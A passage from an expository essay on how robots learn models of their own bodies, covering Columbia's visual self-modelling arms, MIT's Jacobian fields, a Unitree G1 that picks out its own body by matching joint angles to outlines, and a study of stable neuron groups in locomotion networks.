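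Chen and colleagues include the robot's body among the things to vary, which would make the test relevant to self-representation. An experimenter could fit the robot with a gripper whose fingers are 5 cm longer, let it make some practice movements, and then repeat the same instruction in the same scene. A model that had only learned which movement goes with which picture would drive the new fingertips into the table, while one that used information about its own hand would stop 5 cm higher.

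## Robots that learn the shape of their own bodies from images

*A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, a university news release (Evarts, 2019), describes a test much like the one with the longer gripper, done on a robot arm at Columbia University. Researchers replaced one of the arm's parts with a piece that lengthened the gripper and changed its angle. The robot detected the change, learned a new model of itself and went back to moving objects with little loss of performance.

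The arm and the related robots that came before and after it have no language model and can't describe themselves in words. But each has a learned model of its body that researchers can inspect. These models are examples of the kind of representation that a robot run by a language model would need to acquire.

### Early self-models

This line of work began in 2006 with the starfish-shaped robot that Metzinger used as an example of second-order embodiment. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built it with eight motorised joints and sensors for its joint angles and tilt. The robot started with a random movement. Software then produced 15 candidate models of how the parts might fit together, each a small physics simulation, and searched for the movement for which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the software used the result to improve the candidates. After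 16 movements, the software used the best candidate to plan a way of walking.

In 30 runs, this method found the right arrangement of parts 13 times, compared with 7 and 8 times for two versions that chose their movements at random. That gap could be due to chance. The method's advantage was clearer after part of a leg came off, when its average error in estimating the leg's new length was 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 cm and 5.6 cm for the random versions.

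The robot had no access to its true shape, so it couldn't check its model directly. Errors tended to be smaller in runs where the candidates agreed with one another, so agreement could serve as an indirect check, but the correlation was only 0.43.

By 2019, Lipson and Robert Kwiatkowski had replaced the simulations with a neural network. Their arm moved at random along about a thousand paths, and after less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the real arm to within about 4 cm. The arm picked up and delivered objects every time when it could recalibrate its position between steps, and 44% of the time when it had to rely on the model alone for the whole task.

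This robot's network predicted only the position of the end of the arm. A robot could use it to reach a cup, but not to keep its elbow clear of a shelf on the way. Evarts writes that the robot learned "what it is, from scratch", which suggests that the network represented much more than it did.

### The full-body visual self-model

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, set out to model the whole arm. Their network, which they described in *Science Robotics* in 2022, takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and returns a number that indicates whether the body would fill that point:

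$$s = F\bigl(C(X),\,K(A)\bigr)$$

Here $X$ is the point's three coordinates and $A$ is the joint angles. A small network $C$ processes the point, another small network $K$ processes the angles, and $F$ combines their outputs. The output $s$ is the signed distance from the point to the nearest part of the body's surface. It is zero on the surface and, by the usual convention, negative inside the body and positive outside. The angles don't have to be the arm's current ones, so the model can make predictions about poses the arm has never taken.

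For example, a flat arm might have two one-metre links, each 10 cm thick, with its base at (0, 0). The first link lies along the x-axis, and the second turns up 90 degrees at the elbow, so the tip is at (1, 1). The table shows what a perfect model would return for three points, first in this pose and then with the arm straight.

| Point | Second link turned up | Arm straight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | −0.05 m, filled | 0.45 m, free |
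| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.45 m, free | 0.45 m, free |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.45 m, free | −0.05 m, filled |

An engineer could calculate these values from the lengths of the links. The network isn't given the lengths, so it has to learn their effects from examples. If someone made the second link half a metre longer, the straight arm would occupy the point (2.25, 0), but the model would still return "free" until it was trained on new data.

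To collect the examples, Chen and colleagues put four depth cameras around a real robot arm and one above it. The arm moved to random positions, and at each one, software merged the five views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface and stored it with the joint angles. They gathered 7,888 such pairs from the real arm and 10,000 from a simulated one, and set aside 5% for testing.

Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), another news release, describes a robot that finished learning in about three hours. But collecting the real data at roughly eight seconds per example would have taken about 17.5 hours, and Chen and colleagues report a training time of about a day.

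The cameras recorded where the arm's surface was, but not the distance to it from every other point. The researchers therefore used a loss, the quantity that training reduces, that requires only the surface:

$$\mathcal{L} = \int_{\Omega}\bigl|\,\|\nabla_X s\|-1\,\bigr| \;+\; \int_{\Omega_0}\bigl(|s| + 1-\langle \nabla_X s,\, n\rangle\bigr) \;+\; \int_{\Omega\setminus\Omega_0} e^{-\alpha|s|}$$

$\Omega$ is the whole space around the robot, $\Omega_0$ is the observed surface, and $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface, pointing outwards. The gradient $\nabla_X s$ gives the direction in which $s$ grows fastest and how fast it grows in that direction. The first integral makes $s$ behave like a distance, so that moving 1 cm directly away from the body raises it by 1 cm. The second makes $s$ zero on the surface and makes it grow outwards. The third penalises values near zero anywhere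 else, since these would represent a surface where the cameras recorded none. The constant $\alpha$ sets how close to zero a value must be for the penalty to matter.

The trained model was accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace. It also did better than copying the stored body shape with the most similar joint angles, so it had learned more than a set of stored poses.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test similar to the probes that researchers use to examine internal states. They froze the part of the network that processes joint angles and trained two small layers on top of it to predict the position of the end of the arm. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network of the same design that learned the task from scratch. So although the original network was trained only to predict the shape of the whole body, and not the position of the arm's end, this part of it had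 encoded information about how the arm is put together.

### Planning a movement and finding a fault

To touch a ball, the robot needs joint angles that put its body against the ball's surface. Software keeps the network's weights fixed, picks points on the ball, and adjusts the angles to minimize $s$ at those points. The calculation took about three seconds per target, and the arm didn't have to move until it was finished.

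To find a path around an obstacle, a standard planning program proposes poses and uses the learned model of the arm's shape to check whether any part of the arm would overlap the obstacle. In 95 of 100 simulated tasks with a 20 cm cube in the way, the planner found a path that it predicted would be clear, and 92 of those paths were clear. Claude Opus 4.6 did not check for collisions this way before its four-legged robot walked into a trash can.

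The same model can help locate damage. The software compares the predicted body with the one the cameras observe. If the error is much larger than it used to be, something has changed. The software then searches for the joint angles that best match the model's body to the observed one, and compares them with the commanded angles.

Suppose the controller commands the two-link arm to straighten, but the cameras show the arm at (1, 0.5) and nothing at (1.5, 0). The elbow angle that best matches the images is 90 degrees. If it stays at 90 degrees whatever the command, the elbow motor has probably failed. Chen and colleagues simulated this failure on the real arm by unplugging one motor's data cable, and the software identified the right joint from a single observation. They also attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The inferred angles then agreed with the commands, so the software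 attributed the error to a change in the body's shape.

The researchers then recorded more random movements and continued the training. The model needed about 50 new examples and eight minutes to match the altered arm. A system with only general knowledge about robot arms couldn't make this kind of update.

However, the software assumes that the fault is either a broken motor or a changed shape, and can't yet diagnose both at once. It also can't determine whether the robot itself caused its pose. If a person held the elbow at 90 degrees, the mismatch between command and pose would look much the same as one caused by a broken motor.

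### Learning from one ordinary camera

The five depth cameras needed careful calibration, and merging their views added noise. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used one colour camera and no depth measurements in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in February 2025.

The camera stood a metre from a four-jointed arm. The arm moved through combinations of joint angles in 9-degree steps, and the camera saved an image whenever the joints reached their targets. The researchers used 10,000 images for training and validation and another 2,000 for testing. Software reduced each image to a 100-by-100-pixel silhouette.

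A single silhouette doesn't show depth, but silhouettes from many sides narrow down the 3D shape that could have produced them. Hu and colleagues kept the camera fixed and turned the arm, which gives the same views as moving a camera around a still arm.

For each point in space, the network outputs a density $\sigma$, which is above zero where it predicts the body to be, and a visibility $\alpha$, which indicates whether the camera can see that point. To predict a pixel, software adds up the products along the camera's line of sight:

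$$\text{pixel} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \sigma_k\,\alpha_k$$

$M$, the number of points sampled along the line, was 64. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted image and the real silhouette. The visibility term is necessary because the far side of the arm takes up space but doesn't affect the picture.

Early in training, the network tended to settle on an entirely black image, which corresponds to a robot with no body. Most of each silhouette image was black background, so this output was correct for most pixels. The researchers restarted training whenever this happened, and began by training only on the middle of the image, where the arm was.

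The finished model is 333 kilobytes, less than a third the size of the 2022 model. It predicted the test images better than a method that returned the stored image with the most similar joint angles, and it also worked for a second arm with one motor turned by 90 degrees. The second arm used the model to trace a spiral with its tip and to reach a target without hitting obstacles, whose positions the researchers supplied. To simulate damage, the researchers replaced a straight link with a bent one. The model's predictions then stopped matching the camera images until it was retrained on images of the bent arm.

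The method relies on human help. Hu and colleagues write that it needs no prior information about how the arm moves, but they programmed in the rotations of the first two joints, so the network had to learn the effects of only the other two. They also painted the arm black and blue and put it against a plain background so that software could pick it out by colour.

Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur and other image noise made the model's predictions much worse, and that the colour method failed to isolate the robot against cluttered, colourful backgrounds. They trained another network to label each pixel as robot or background. This makes the method more practical, but the self-model still relies on a separate program to identify which pixels are the robot.

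### Accurate pictures of the wrong joints

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing images, because they had no direct way to measure the real arm's 3D shape. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, show that image comparisons can miss errors in an arm's position. They made two models of the same simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the axes of its joints. The models scored almost equally on a standard measure of image quality, but one placed the end of the arm an average of 34.2 mm from its true position, and the other 2.5 mm. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model scored higher on image quality.

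Calculations within the model didn't reveal the error either. With both models, software could find joint angles that put the arm's predicted endpoint within about 0.03 mm of a target. When the arm moved to those angles, it missed by 2.3 mm with the better model and 7.6 mm with the worse one.

On a real six-jointed arm, the predictions of Chen and Tan's model were off by a median of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a standard model calibrated for that arm. But their model had the advantage of a few outside measurements of where the end of the arm was, which images couldn't provide. Chen and Tan also told the system which joint was attached to which.

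Some facts about a body may not be visible. One part of the simulated arm is a nearly uniform cylinder, so the images contained little evidence of whether it was turning. The researchers had to supply that part's outline separately. A person can feel a forearm rotate in the dark, and a robot's joint sensors provide a similar signal, but a model that learns from pictures needs images that show some effect of the movement.

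### Predicting motion instead of shape

A soft robot hand may have no joint angles to measure, because its fingers bend along their whole length. The Columbia models couldn't represent such a hand without a different input. *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at MIT that needs only an image of the robot. *Nature* published the paper in June 2025.

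Their network learns the robot's shape and also a *Jacobian field*, which predicts how each point on the body will move if the motor command changes slightly:

$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u$$

Here $\delta u$ is the change in the command, $\delta x$ is the resulting movement of the point $x$, and $J$ is a matrix that the network computes from the point and the image $I$.

In the two-link example, with the second link turned up, the matrix for the point (1, 0.5) would be

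$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left column gives the effect of the shoulder motor, and the right column gives the effect of the elbow motor. If the shoulder turns by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the point moves roughly 5 cm left and 10 cm up. The same turn at the elbow moves it 5 cm left. For the point (0.5, 0), halfway along the first link, the right column would be all zeros, because bending the elbow doesn't move that link.

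A shape model can represent the arm perfectly in every pose without specifying which motor commands move it from one pose to another. This didn't matter much in the Columbia robots, because ordinary motors turned each joint to the requested angle. A Jacobian field links commands directly to movement, so it is closer to the forward model in Gallagher's account, but it holds only for small changes around the current pose. The shape model can check in one step whether the arm would fit behind a cupboard across the room, whereas a system with only a Jacobian field would have to predict a long series of small movements to get there, and the errors could add up.

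To train the network, Li and colleagues recorded two to three hours of random movements with 12 cameras. The network received an image from one camera and the change in the command, and predicted how the pixels in another camera's view would move. It learned which motor drives which part of the body without anyone labelling the parts. After training, the system needed only one camera to control the robot, and it made corrections about 12 times a second.

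The method worked on four quite different machines. It opened and closed the fingers of a rigid 16-jointed hand with errors below 3 degrees per joint, and guided a $270 educational arm, whose cheap motors have a lot of play, to within 6 mm of its targets. The researchers also glued a rod with 350 g of weights to a soft, wrist-like platform, which made the platform tilt even at rest. Without retraining, the system brought it to its target pose with an error of 7.3 mm.

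That last result shows that a robot can cope with a changed body without learning a new model of it, which is a reason for caution about damage tests in general. The network's weights had not changed, and the camera let the system correct its errors as they appeared. The Columbia experiments are better evidence of learning, because the researchers compared the predicted body with the real one before and after retraining.

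*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a more recent system that leaves out the 3D shape. Its network assigns a small matrix to every pixel of the camera image and predicts how that pixel will move when the command changes. Software then works backwards from a desired motion in the image to the command. Leaving out the 3D shape allowed a much larger network, but such a model has no direct way to predict whether the hidden back of an elbow will hit a wall.

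*DIJE* (Toshimitsu, Kawaharazuka and colleagues, 2025) used a similar estimate for each pixel to distinguish a robot's own movement from other movement, even where the two overlapped. Since the estimate predicts the effect of the robot's command, any motion it doesn't predict probably has another cause. The robot could therefore try to tell whether it had caused a movement, which the 2022 arm could not.

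A self-model doesn't need a view of the body. The one in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) predicts the robot's future states from motor commands and video from the robot's own viewpoint. To do this well, it has to learn the effects of properties such as weight and friction, which a silhouette doesn't show. Work on shape also continues, with *BendGS* (2026) extending visual self-modelling to robots that bend along their whole length.

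### Is a body model a self-model?

In Columbia Engineering's release, Lipson calls self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" but describes the 2022 robot's version as "trivial compared to that of humans". MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* credits Jacobian fields with giving robots "a kind of bodily self-awareness". If awareness means experience, none of these experiments tests for it. An easier dispute to settle is whether the models represent the robot itself or just an object that happens to be the robot.

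The 2022 model seems to qualify as a self-representation in the functional sense. It predicts what space the arm would fill in new poses, the arm follows paths chosen with those predictions, and the predictions change after the arm itself changes. The sentence "I am a wheeled robot" has less of a function than this if the robot's steering doesn't depend on it.

Sceptics can reply that engineers decided in advance what each robot could discover. The starfish robot's software considered only flat arrangements of eight limbs, and after damage it could change the limbs' sizes but not how they were connected. Chen and colleagues chose which two faults their software could diagnose, and Hu and colleagues chose which joints their network had to learn. These choices undermine Columbia Engineering's statement that the 2022 robot learned its body "without any human assistance". They are a weaker reason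 to deny that the result is a self-representation, because animals also start with some built-in structure.

The more serious objection is that nothing in the network marks the body as the robot's own. A network trained on the joint angles and images of one arm would work just as well for an identical arm beside it, because it has learned what arms of that kind are like and nothing in its weights distinguishes one from the other.

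The network's connections arguably determine whose body it represents, since it receives joint angles from this robot and its predictions guide this robot's motors. The maps in a human brain presumably don't need a label reading "mine" either. But people made the robot's connections, and the robot has no way to check them. If someone turned the 2022 robot's cameras towards a second arm that was standing still, the predictions would fail, and the software, which can't diagnose that it is viewing the wrong arm, would probably diagnose broken motors.

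Language models that steer robots have almost the reverse problem, because they can use the words "my arm" correctly without having a comparable model of the arm. An engineer could combine the two by letting a language model look up predictions from a separate body model. Le Fil Robotique's *Connaître son corps* (2026) describes a system along these lines, KnowBody, which builds a partial model of a robot's body from one recorded movement unrelated to the task. A frozen vision-language model then uses the body model to choose actions and interpret earlier ones, and the system keeps revising the body model. The information about the body is still outside the language model's weights, but it comes from the robot's own movement and affects what the robot does next.

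*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, notes that two earlier studies assume the robot already knows which body in the camera's view is its own. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) starts without that information, so it has to find its own body among several before it can learn its shape.

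## Robots that pick out their own body among others

A robot that learns its shape from pictures has to identify which body in them is its own. Knowing its shape would help, but it hasn't learned that yet. The Columbia robots avoided this circular problem because each arm was the only body in view, but a robot that shares a room with people or with other robots of the same make will face it.

Proprioception can help a robot identify its own body, because the robot's joint sensors respond only to that body. If they register a raised left arm and only one visible body has its left arm raised, that body is probably the robot's own. But the robot first has to learn what a given set of joint angles looks like from outside, which seems to require the body model it lacks. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, published in June 2026, Yurun Chen,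 Tianyuan Gao and colleagues describe a humanoid that learned this without being told which body was its own.

### Felt and seen movement in infants

The idea comes from research on infants. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, sat five-month-olds in front of two screens, one showing the infant's own legs live and the other showing a recording of another infant's legs. All the infants wore yellow booties. They spent 65% of their looking time on the other infant's legs, perhaps because they found their own less interesting.

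Bahrick and Watson hid the infants' legs under a large bib so that they couldn't compare the screen with their own legs directly, and the figure was 66%. To test whether the infants were recognising their own clothes or the shape of their legs, both screens then showed the same infant's legs, one live and one recorded a few minutes earlier. The infants looked at the recording 69% of the time, so they must have noticed that the live picture matched the movements they felt.

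Three-month-olds showed no overall preference in the bib experiment. But *Perceived self in infancy* (Rochat and Striano, 2000) describes other experiments in which infants of that age looked longer at a live view of their legs when the view reversed the direction of their movements.

An infant may notice a match without recognising itself. Bahrick and Watson leave open whether the infants took the match to mean that the legs were theirs. Rochat and Striano favour the view that they did, arguing that an infant can feel only its own body move from within, so any match with proprioception is already about itself. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* argues instead that young infants are agents who do not yet know it. A robot choosing between two bodies needs only to detect the match.

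Infants may also have a body model from the start. *How Action Shapes Body Ownership Momentarily and Throughout the Lifespan* (Liesner, Hinz and Kunde, 2021) discusses a theory by Manos Tsakiris in which the brain first checks what it sees against a fixed model of the body, and only then looks for a match with what it feels. The infant studies can't rule this out. Yurun Chen and colleagues reverse the order, putting the match first and the detailed body model later. If this works in a robot, it shows that the circular problem can be solved, but not that infants solve it the same way.

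### Two bodies and two moments

The robot was a Unitree G1, the same 29-jointed humanoid that Artificial Analysis used in simulation. A fixed camera stood 1.93 metres in front of it. The researchers recorded 25,667 pictures of the G1 with a person nearby and stored the joint angles for each one. They also generated 9,000 simulated pictures with two identical G1s.

Suppose that at one moment the robot raises its left arm while a person crouches beside it. A minute later, the robot's arms hang down while the person stretches both arms out. That gives two sets of joint angles and four outlines. Nobody labels the outlines, but the first set of joint angles must fit one of the two outlines from the first moment, and it probably fits neither outline from the second. The training uses only this fact:

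1. A ready-made program, SAM 3, outlines the two bodies in each picture. Other software centres and rescales the outlines, so that position and size no longer matter.
2. One network converts the joint angles and the direction the robot is facing into a short list of numbers. Another network does the same for each outline. The more alike two lists are, the higher their similarity $s$.
3. For each moment, the system blends the two outlines' lists, giving more weight to the one that better fits that moment's joint angles.
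4. Training adjusts both networks so that each set of joint angles is more similar to the blend from its own moment than to blends from other moments.

The weight of outline $k$ in the blend is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k/0.003}}{e^{s_1/0.003}+e^{s_2/0.003}}$$

The small constant makes the choice very sharp. If the two similarities are 0.90 and 0.89, the first outline gets 97% of the weight. With only two moments, the loss for the first one would be

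$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{S_{11}/0.01}}{e^{S_{11}/0.01}+e^{S_{12}/0.01}}$$

Here $S_{11}$ is how similar the first moment's joint angles are to that moment's blend, and $S_{12}$ is how similar they are to the second moment's blend. The loss falls as $S_{11}$ rises above $S_{12}$. Engineers call this *contrastive* training. In practice the system compares 32 moments at a time.

At first, the system may well favour the person's outline. It would then have to link a raised robot arm with a crouching person, who might be standing the next time the robot raised that arm. The robot's own outline looks much the same whenever its joint angles and direction are the same, so over thousands of pictures it's the only outline the system can learn to match.

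This depends on the two bodies moving independently. If the person had copied the robot throughout, both outlines would have matched the joint angles.

### How often it chose correctly

The table gives the share of pictures in which each system chose the right body. Guessing would score 50%.

| System | Beside a person | Beside an identical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 99.69% | 99.50% |
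| Same, with the two outlines weighted equally in training | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |

When the robot was beside a person, the trained networks could have picked it out just by favouring robot-shaped outlines. But they did almost as well at choosing between identical robots, where that wouldn't help. The researchers also found that the networks matched joint angles much more closely to the robot's outline from the same moment than to its outlines from other moments, so the networks had learned about poses.

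The test with identical robots was easier than it sounds, because the researchers made each pair by combining two separate simulated robots at random. Their poses were usually unrelated, and neither robot hid part of the other. The networks also take a single still picture as input, so two G1s going through the same routine a fraction of a second apart would look almost the same to them. Nico, the humanoid that recognised itself by timing, could use such a delay to tell its own movement from a copy.

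The result also depended on some tuning. With lists of 8 numbers instead of 16, accuracy beside a person fell to 75%, and making the choice between outlines much less sharp lowered it to 69%. The main figure of 99.69% seems to come from the same pictures used to compare these settings, so it may be slightly too high.

SAM 3 had already divided the picture into bodies, so the networks only had to choose between two outlines. One of these was always the robot's, and "neither" was not a possible output. The experiment therefore did not test Butz and colleagues' proposal that the division between body and world emerges from learning.

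### From an outline to a body model

The chosen outlines then served as training data for a visual self-model. It resembles Hu and colleagues' model of a four-jointed arm, but extends it to all 29 of the humanoid's joints and to the robot's position and orientation.

To test how much the choice mattered, Yurun Chen and colleagues replaced some of the robot's outlines with those of the other body and retrained the model. They measured the overlap between predicted and true outlines as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

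| Share of training outlines that were correct | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.11 |

The overlap was also 0.90 with the outlines the robot had chosen itself. As the number of wrong outlines increased, the model began to predict a faint second body where the other one had stood.

The collapse at 50% is partly due to the measure, which counts a point as body only if its predicted value is above 0.5. If half the training outlines are wrong, a typical point on the robot's body is labelled "body" only about half the time, so its predicted value is close to 0.5. The average error per pixel rose much less, from 0.045 at 60% to 0.056 at 50%. Still, a robot that often mistakes another body for its own learns a worse model of itself.

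The real robot then used its model to touch a small night-light on a table. Software adjusted the seven joint angles of the left arm until the predicted centre of the hand reached the light. In 44 of 50 attempts, the hand came within 10 cm, which was close enough to switch the light on. In a harder task, the robot had to reach through a round hole, 20 cm across, in a board. The planner used the model to reject poses in which the arm would hit the board, and the robot succeeded in 10 of 14 settings.

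These are fairly lenient tests, since the hand is about 14 cm long. The model also covers only shape and has no information about balance, so the robot needed support to stay up when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

### Why the language models did badly

The VLMs received the same scene and joint angles as the trained networks. Yurun Chen and colleagues describe the VLMs' scores as "at or only marginally above chance" and conclude that today's VLMs can't identify which body in view has a given set of joint angles.

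LLaVA's 77% score when the other body was a person doesn't fit that description. Its score fell to 49% when the other body was an identical robot, so it probably wasn't using the joint angles. It may have picked the body that looked like a robot.

GPT-5.5 may also have favoured one side of the picture. In the real recordings, the G1 stood 46 cm to the left of the centre of the scene. If it was the body on the left in 77% of the test pictures, a model that always answered "left" would score 77%, and one that answered "left" 37% of the time regardless of the picture would score 43%, the same as GPT-5.5. Other VLMs have shown such preferences. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, found that one small model partly fell back on "left" when they altered its information about position. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) reports that in a visual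 search task GPT-4o favoured the top right of the picture and Claude Sonnet the bottom left. Swapping the two bodies and asking again would show whether side preferences explain the scores.

GPT-5.5's 43% is also strange because the model can surely tell a robot from a person in a photograph, so it should have scored near 100% if the prompt told it that it was the robot. Either the prompt left this out or the model saw less than a photograph, such as bare outlines. The researchers don't report the prompt, so it's unclear whether the models were told which number belonged to which joint or what an angle of zero looked like, and a human engineer would do badly without that information too.

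The scores beside an identical robot are more interesting, because the models couldn't tell the two robots apart by appearance. The paper doesn't report how many pictures the VLMs saw, but GPT-5.5's 61.67% and Gemini's 59.44% can both be exact only if there were at least 180. With 180 pictures, random guessing would do at least as well as GPT-5.5 about 0.1% of the time and at least as well as Gemini about 0.7%. Unless side preferences helped here too, both models apparently got some information from the joint angles, but far too little to identify their own body reliably.

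The comparison is also uneven because the specialist had learned from thousands of pictures of this robot, taken from this camera, and the VLMs had none. A single example was enough for Claude Mythos Preview to do well in Berman and colleagues' hallway test, so a fairer test would put some matched pictures and joint angles in the prompt, or train a VLM on the same recordings. It should also include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which might write a program that draws the expected outline from the G1's published dimensions.

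The models here received joint angles, which didn't help much. This bears on the dispute about missing input, because the lack of proprioception in *HumanCLAW* might have explained why its models had a poor sense of where their bodies were. Raw numbers are apparently not enough, at least without examples or an explanation of what they mean.

### Trained policies and a second robot

Training on a robot's movements doesn't guarantee that a system can pick out its own body. *Raising Body Ownership in End-to-End Visuomotor Policy Learning via Robot-Centric Pooling* (Zhuang, Kyrki and Kragic, 2024) tested small networks that had learned to reach for objects using camera images and joint angles. The networks had no language model, but the test is close to one that would show whether a vision-language-action model matches its joint readings to the right arm when a second, identical arm is present.

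When a second robot was in view of the real camera, ordinary networks succeeded less than 15% of the time. The researchers then added a component that compares the joint angles with each region of the image and selects the best match. They trained it contrastively, using images with a second copy of the robot digitally added in a different pose. With this component, the second robot's presence reduced the success rate only from 96% to 92%.

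The ordinary networks had enough information to tell the arms apart, but their training pictures contained only one arm, so they never had to. Still, they may not have mistaken the second arm for their own, since one of them also failed completely in simulation when the researchers put a distractor, such as a pot plant, in front of the robot. If a network confuses the two arms, its movements should change with the second arm's pose, an effect a plant couldn't produce.

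Zhuang and colleagues' software used the camera's known position to cut the robot out of the training pictures, so they didn't have to solve the circular problem. In their test with other agents, Ziliotto and colleagues gave the language models no joint angles, so the models couldn't match angles to a body.

### Whose joint angles?

The G1 study partly answers the objection that nothing in a body model marks the body as the robot's own. The G1 can pick out its own body from identical ones, using information that comes from only one of them.

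Liesner and colleagues explain how sensations from within the body distinguish it from the objects it moves. Someone hammering in a nail can predict the movement of the hand, the hammer and the nail about equally well, but only the hand produces such sensations. A robot that counted everything it could control as its body might include the hammer.

These results favour the self-model view. A system without language learned to identify its body, built a model of that body and used the model to act, while general knowledge about robots helped the VLMs little. The results support the sensorimotor view less strongly. As that view predicts, the robot used its own sensory data to tell its body from others, but it didn't have to choose its movements or predict their results to learn this.

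It therefore covers whether a robot can recognize its own body, but not whether it can tell that it caused a movement. People can also have a sense of owning a body part without a sense of controlling it. *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* describes a version of the rubber hand illusion with moving fingers, in which participants whose fingers were moved for them felt that the rubber hand was theirs but not that they were controlling it. If a person lifted the G1's arm, its joint sensors would register the movement and the system would correctly pick out its body, but it would have no sign that someone else had caused the movement.

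The position of the camera also limits the result. The G1 saw itself through a camera almost two metres away. Most robots run by language models see through a camera on their head or chest, so their arms usually enter from the edge of the picture and their legs may not appear at all. The networks would have to learn the match again for that view, and even if the same camera were moved.

Like the Columbia arm, the G1 has no way to check its own connections. If someone connected it to the other robot's joint sensors but left its motor connections unchanged, it would pick out the other robot as its own body. It would then plan a reach using that robot's joint angles and send the commands to its own arm.

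## Does a representation of the body form without being built in?

The G1 and the Columbia arm learned models of their bodies because engineers gave each a network for that purpose. A network that only learns to act might still form a model of the body. A robot uses the same legs to walk, turn and hop, so anything it learns about how they respond to commands helps with all three. If training keeps what is useful and rewrites the rest, information about the body should end up in the part of the network that changes least.

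Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), at the Columbia laboratory behind the self-modelling arm, turned this idea into a definition. They propose to look for a system's self in whatever part of its processing stays most constant while it learns new skills, because "our self is the most persistent aspect of our experiences". This requires no self-report from the robot and no prior idea of what a self would look like inside a network. But the definition doesn't mention the body. It identifies a self by how little it changes rather than by what it represents, which is how Metzinger identifies a self-model, so the link to the body needs separate evidence.

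### Three behaviours on one body

The main experiment used a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. The robot learned by trial and error, using a small network with two layers of 150 neurons. The network received 48 numbers about the robot's state and output eight joint commands.

The robot first learned to walk. Once its rewards levelled off, the researchers began rewarding it for turning in place, then for moving its body upwards, which made it hop. The cycle then repeated, up to 50 times. The network's weights carried over between phases, and only the reward changed. Control robots followed the same schedule but practised a single behaviour throughout.

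The researchers repeated the experiment with a six-legged robot with 18 joints and a robot arm that learned sets of three to five tasks, such as hammering and closing a window. They also built a small physical quadruped, but it only replayed joint angles from the simulation.

### Finding the stable group

To compare networks from different phases, the researchers fed them all the same set of recorded sensor states. Each neuron's activity across those states forms a list of numbers, $a_i$, and the similarity between two neurons is

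$$R_{ij} = \cos(a_i, a_j)$$

The researchers linked two neurons if the absolute value of $R_{ij}$ was at least 0.70. Neurons that were linked, directly or through others, formed a group. They called the largest group the "self" and pooled all the others as the "task" part.

A neuron's role can move to a different neuron during training, so they paired up the neurons of successive networks to make the total similarity as high as possible. Each pair then got a persistence score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. Half of it measured how similar the two neurons' activity was, and half how similar their relations to the other neurons were. The stability gap at each change of behaviour is

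$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{i\,\in\,\text{task}} 100(1-p_i) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\,\in\,\text{self}} 100(1-p_i)$$

For example, if persistence averaged 0.90 in the self group and 0.73 in the rest, the gap would be 17 percentage points.

The gap averaged 16.9 points across 916 changes of behaviour in ten runs. The stable group contained about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer. The controls showed little or no gap in the first layer and a much smaller one in the second. The six-legged robot and the arm showed the same pattern as the four-legged one.

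The paper reports a probability of about $10^{-5956}$ that a gap this large would arise by chance, but warns against taking the number literally because changes of behaviour within one run aren't independent. The ten runs are independent, though, and the gap was consistent across them, so it is very probably real.

It is harder to judge how much of the result comes from the method. The gap held across a wide range of similarity thresholds, but the size of the group changed with the threshold. A low threshold merges most neurons into one group, and a very high one breaks the groups up. The researchers chose 0.70 partly because it produced groups of reasonable size, and used 0.55 for the six-legged robot and 0.90 for the arm. So the figure of 80 neurons doesn't measure the size of the robot's self.

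The pairing step may also favour large groups. A neuron with dozens of near-copies will have a close match in the next network even if training has reshuffled everything, while an unusual neuron may have none. The controls don't rule this out, because their first layers contained no comparably clean group. Scoring networks from two separate runs in the same way would give a baseline. These networks share no training history, so any "persistence" between them must come from the pairing or from similar solutions to the same problem.

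### Freezing and damaging the group

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues argue that the stable group helps the body act, rather than being an inert leftover. They tested this in two ways as the robot moved on to a new behaviour. In one test, they froze either neurons from the stable group or the same number from the rest, preventing them from changing during the new training. In the other, they damaged up to 40 neurons per layer by resetting them to random values of a similar size.

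Freezing the stable group was less harmful than freezing the others, by a median of 1.6% of the evaluation window over 594 matched pairs. The evaluation window is the stretch of training over which the researchers compared the two. Damaging the stable group was more harmful than damaging the others, by a median of 0.6% of the window over 504 pairs. The mean for damage was 2.6%, so a minority of cases with large effects probably account for much of the difference.

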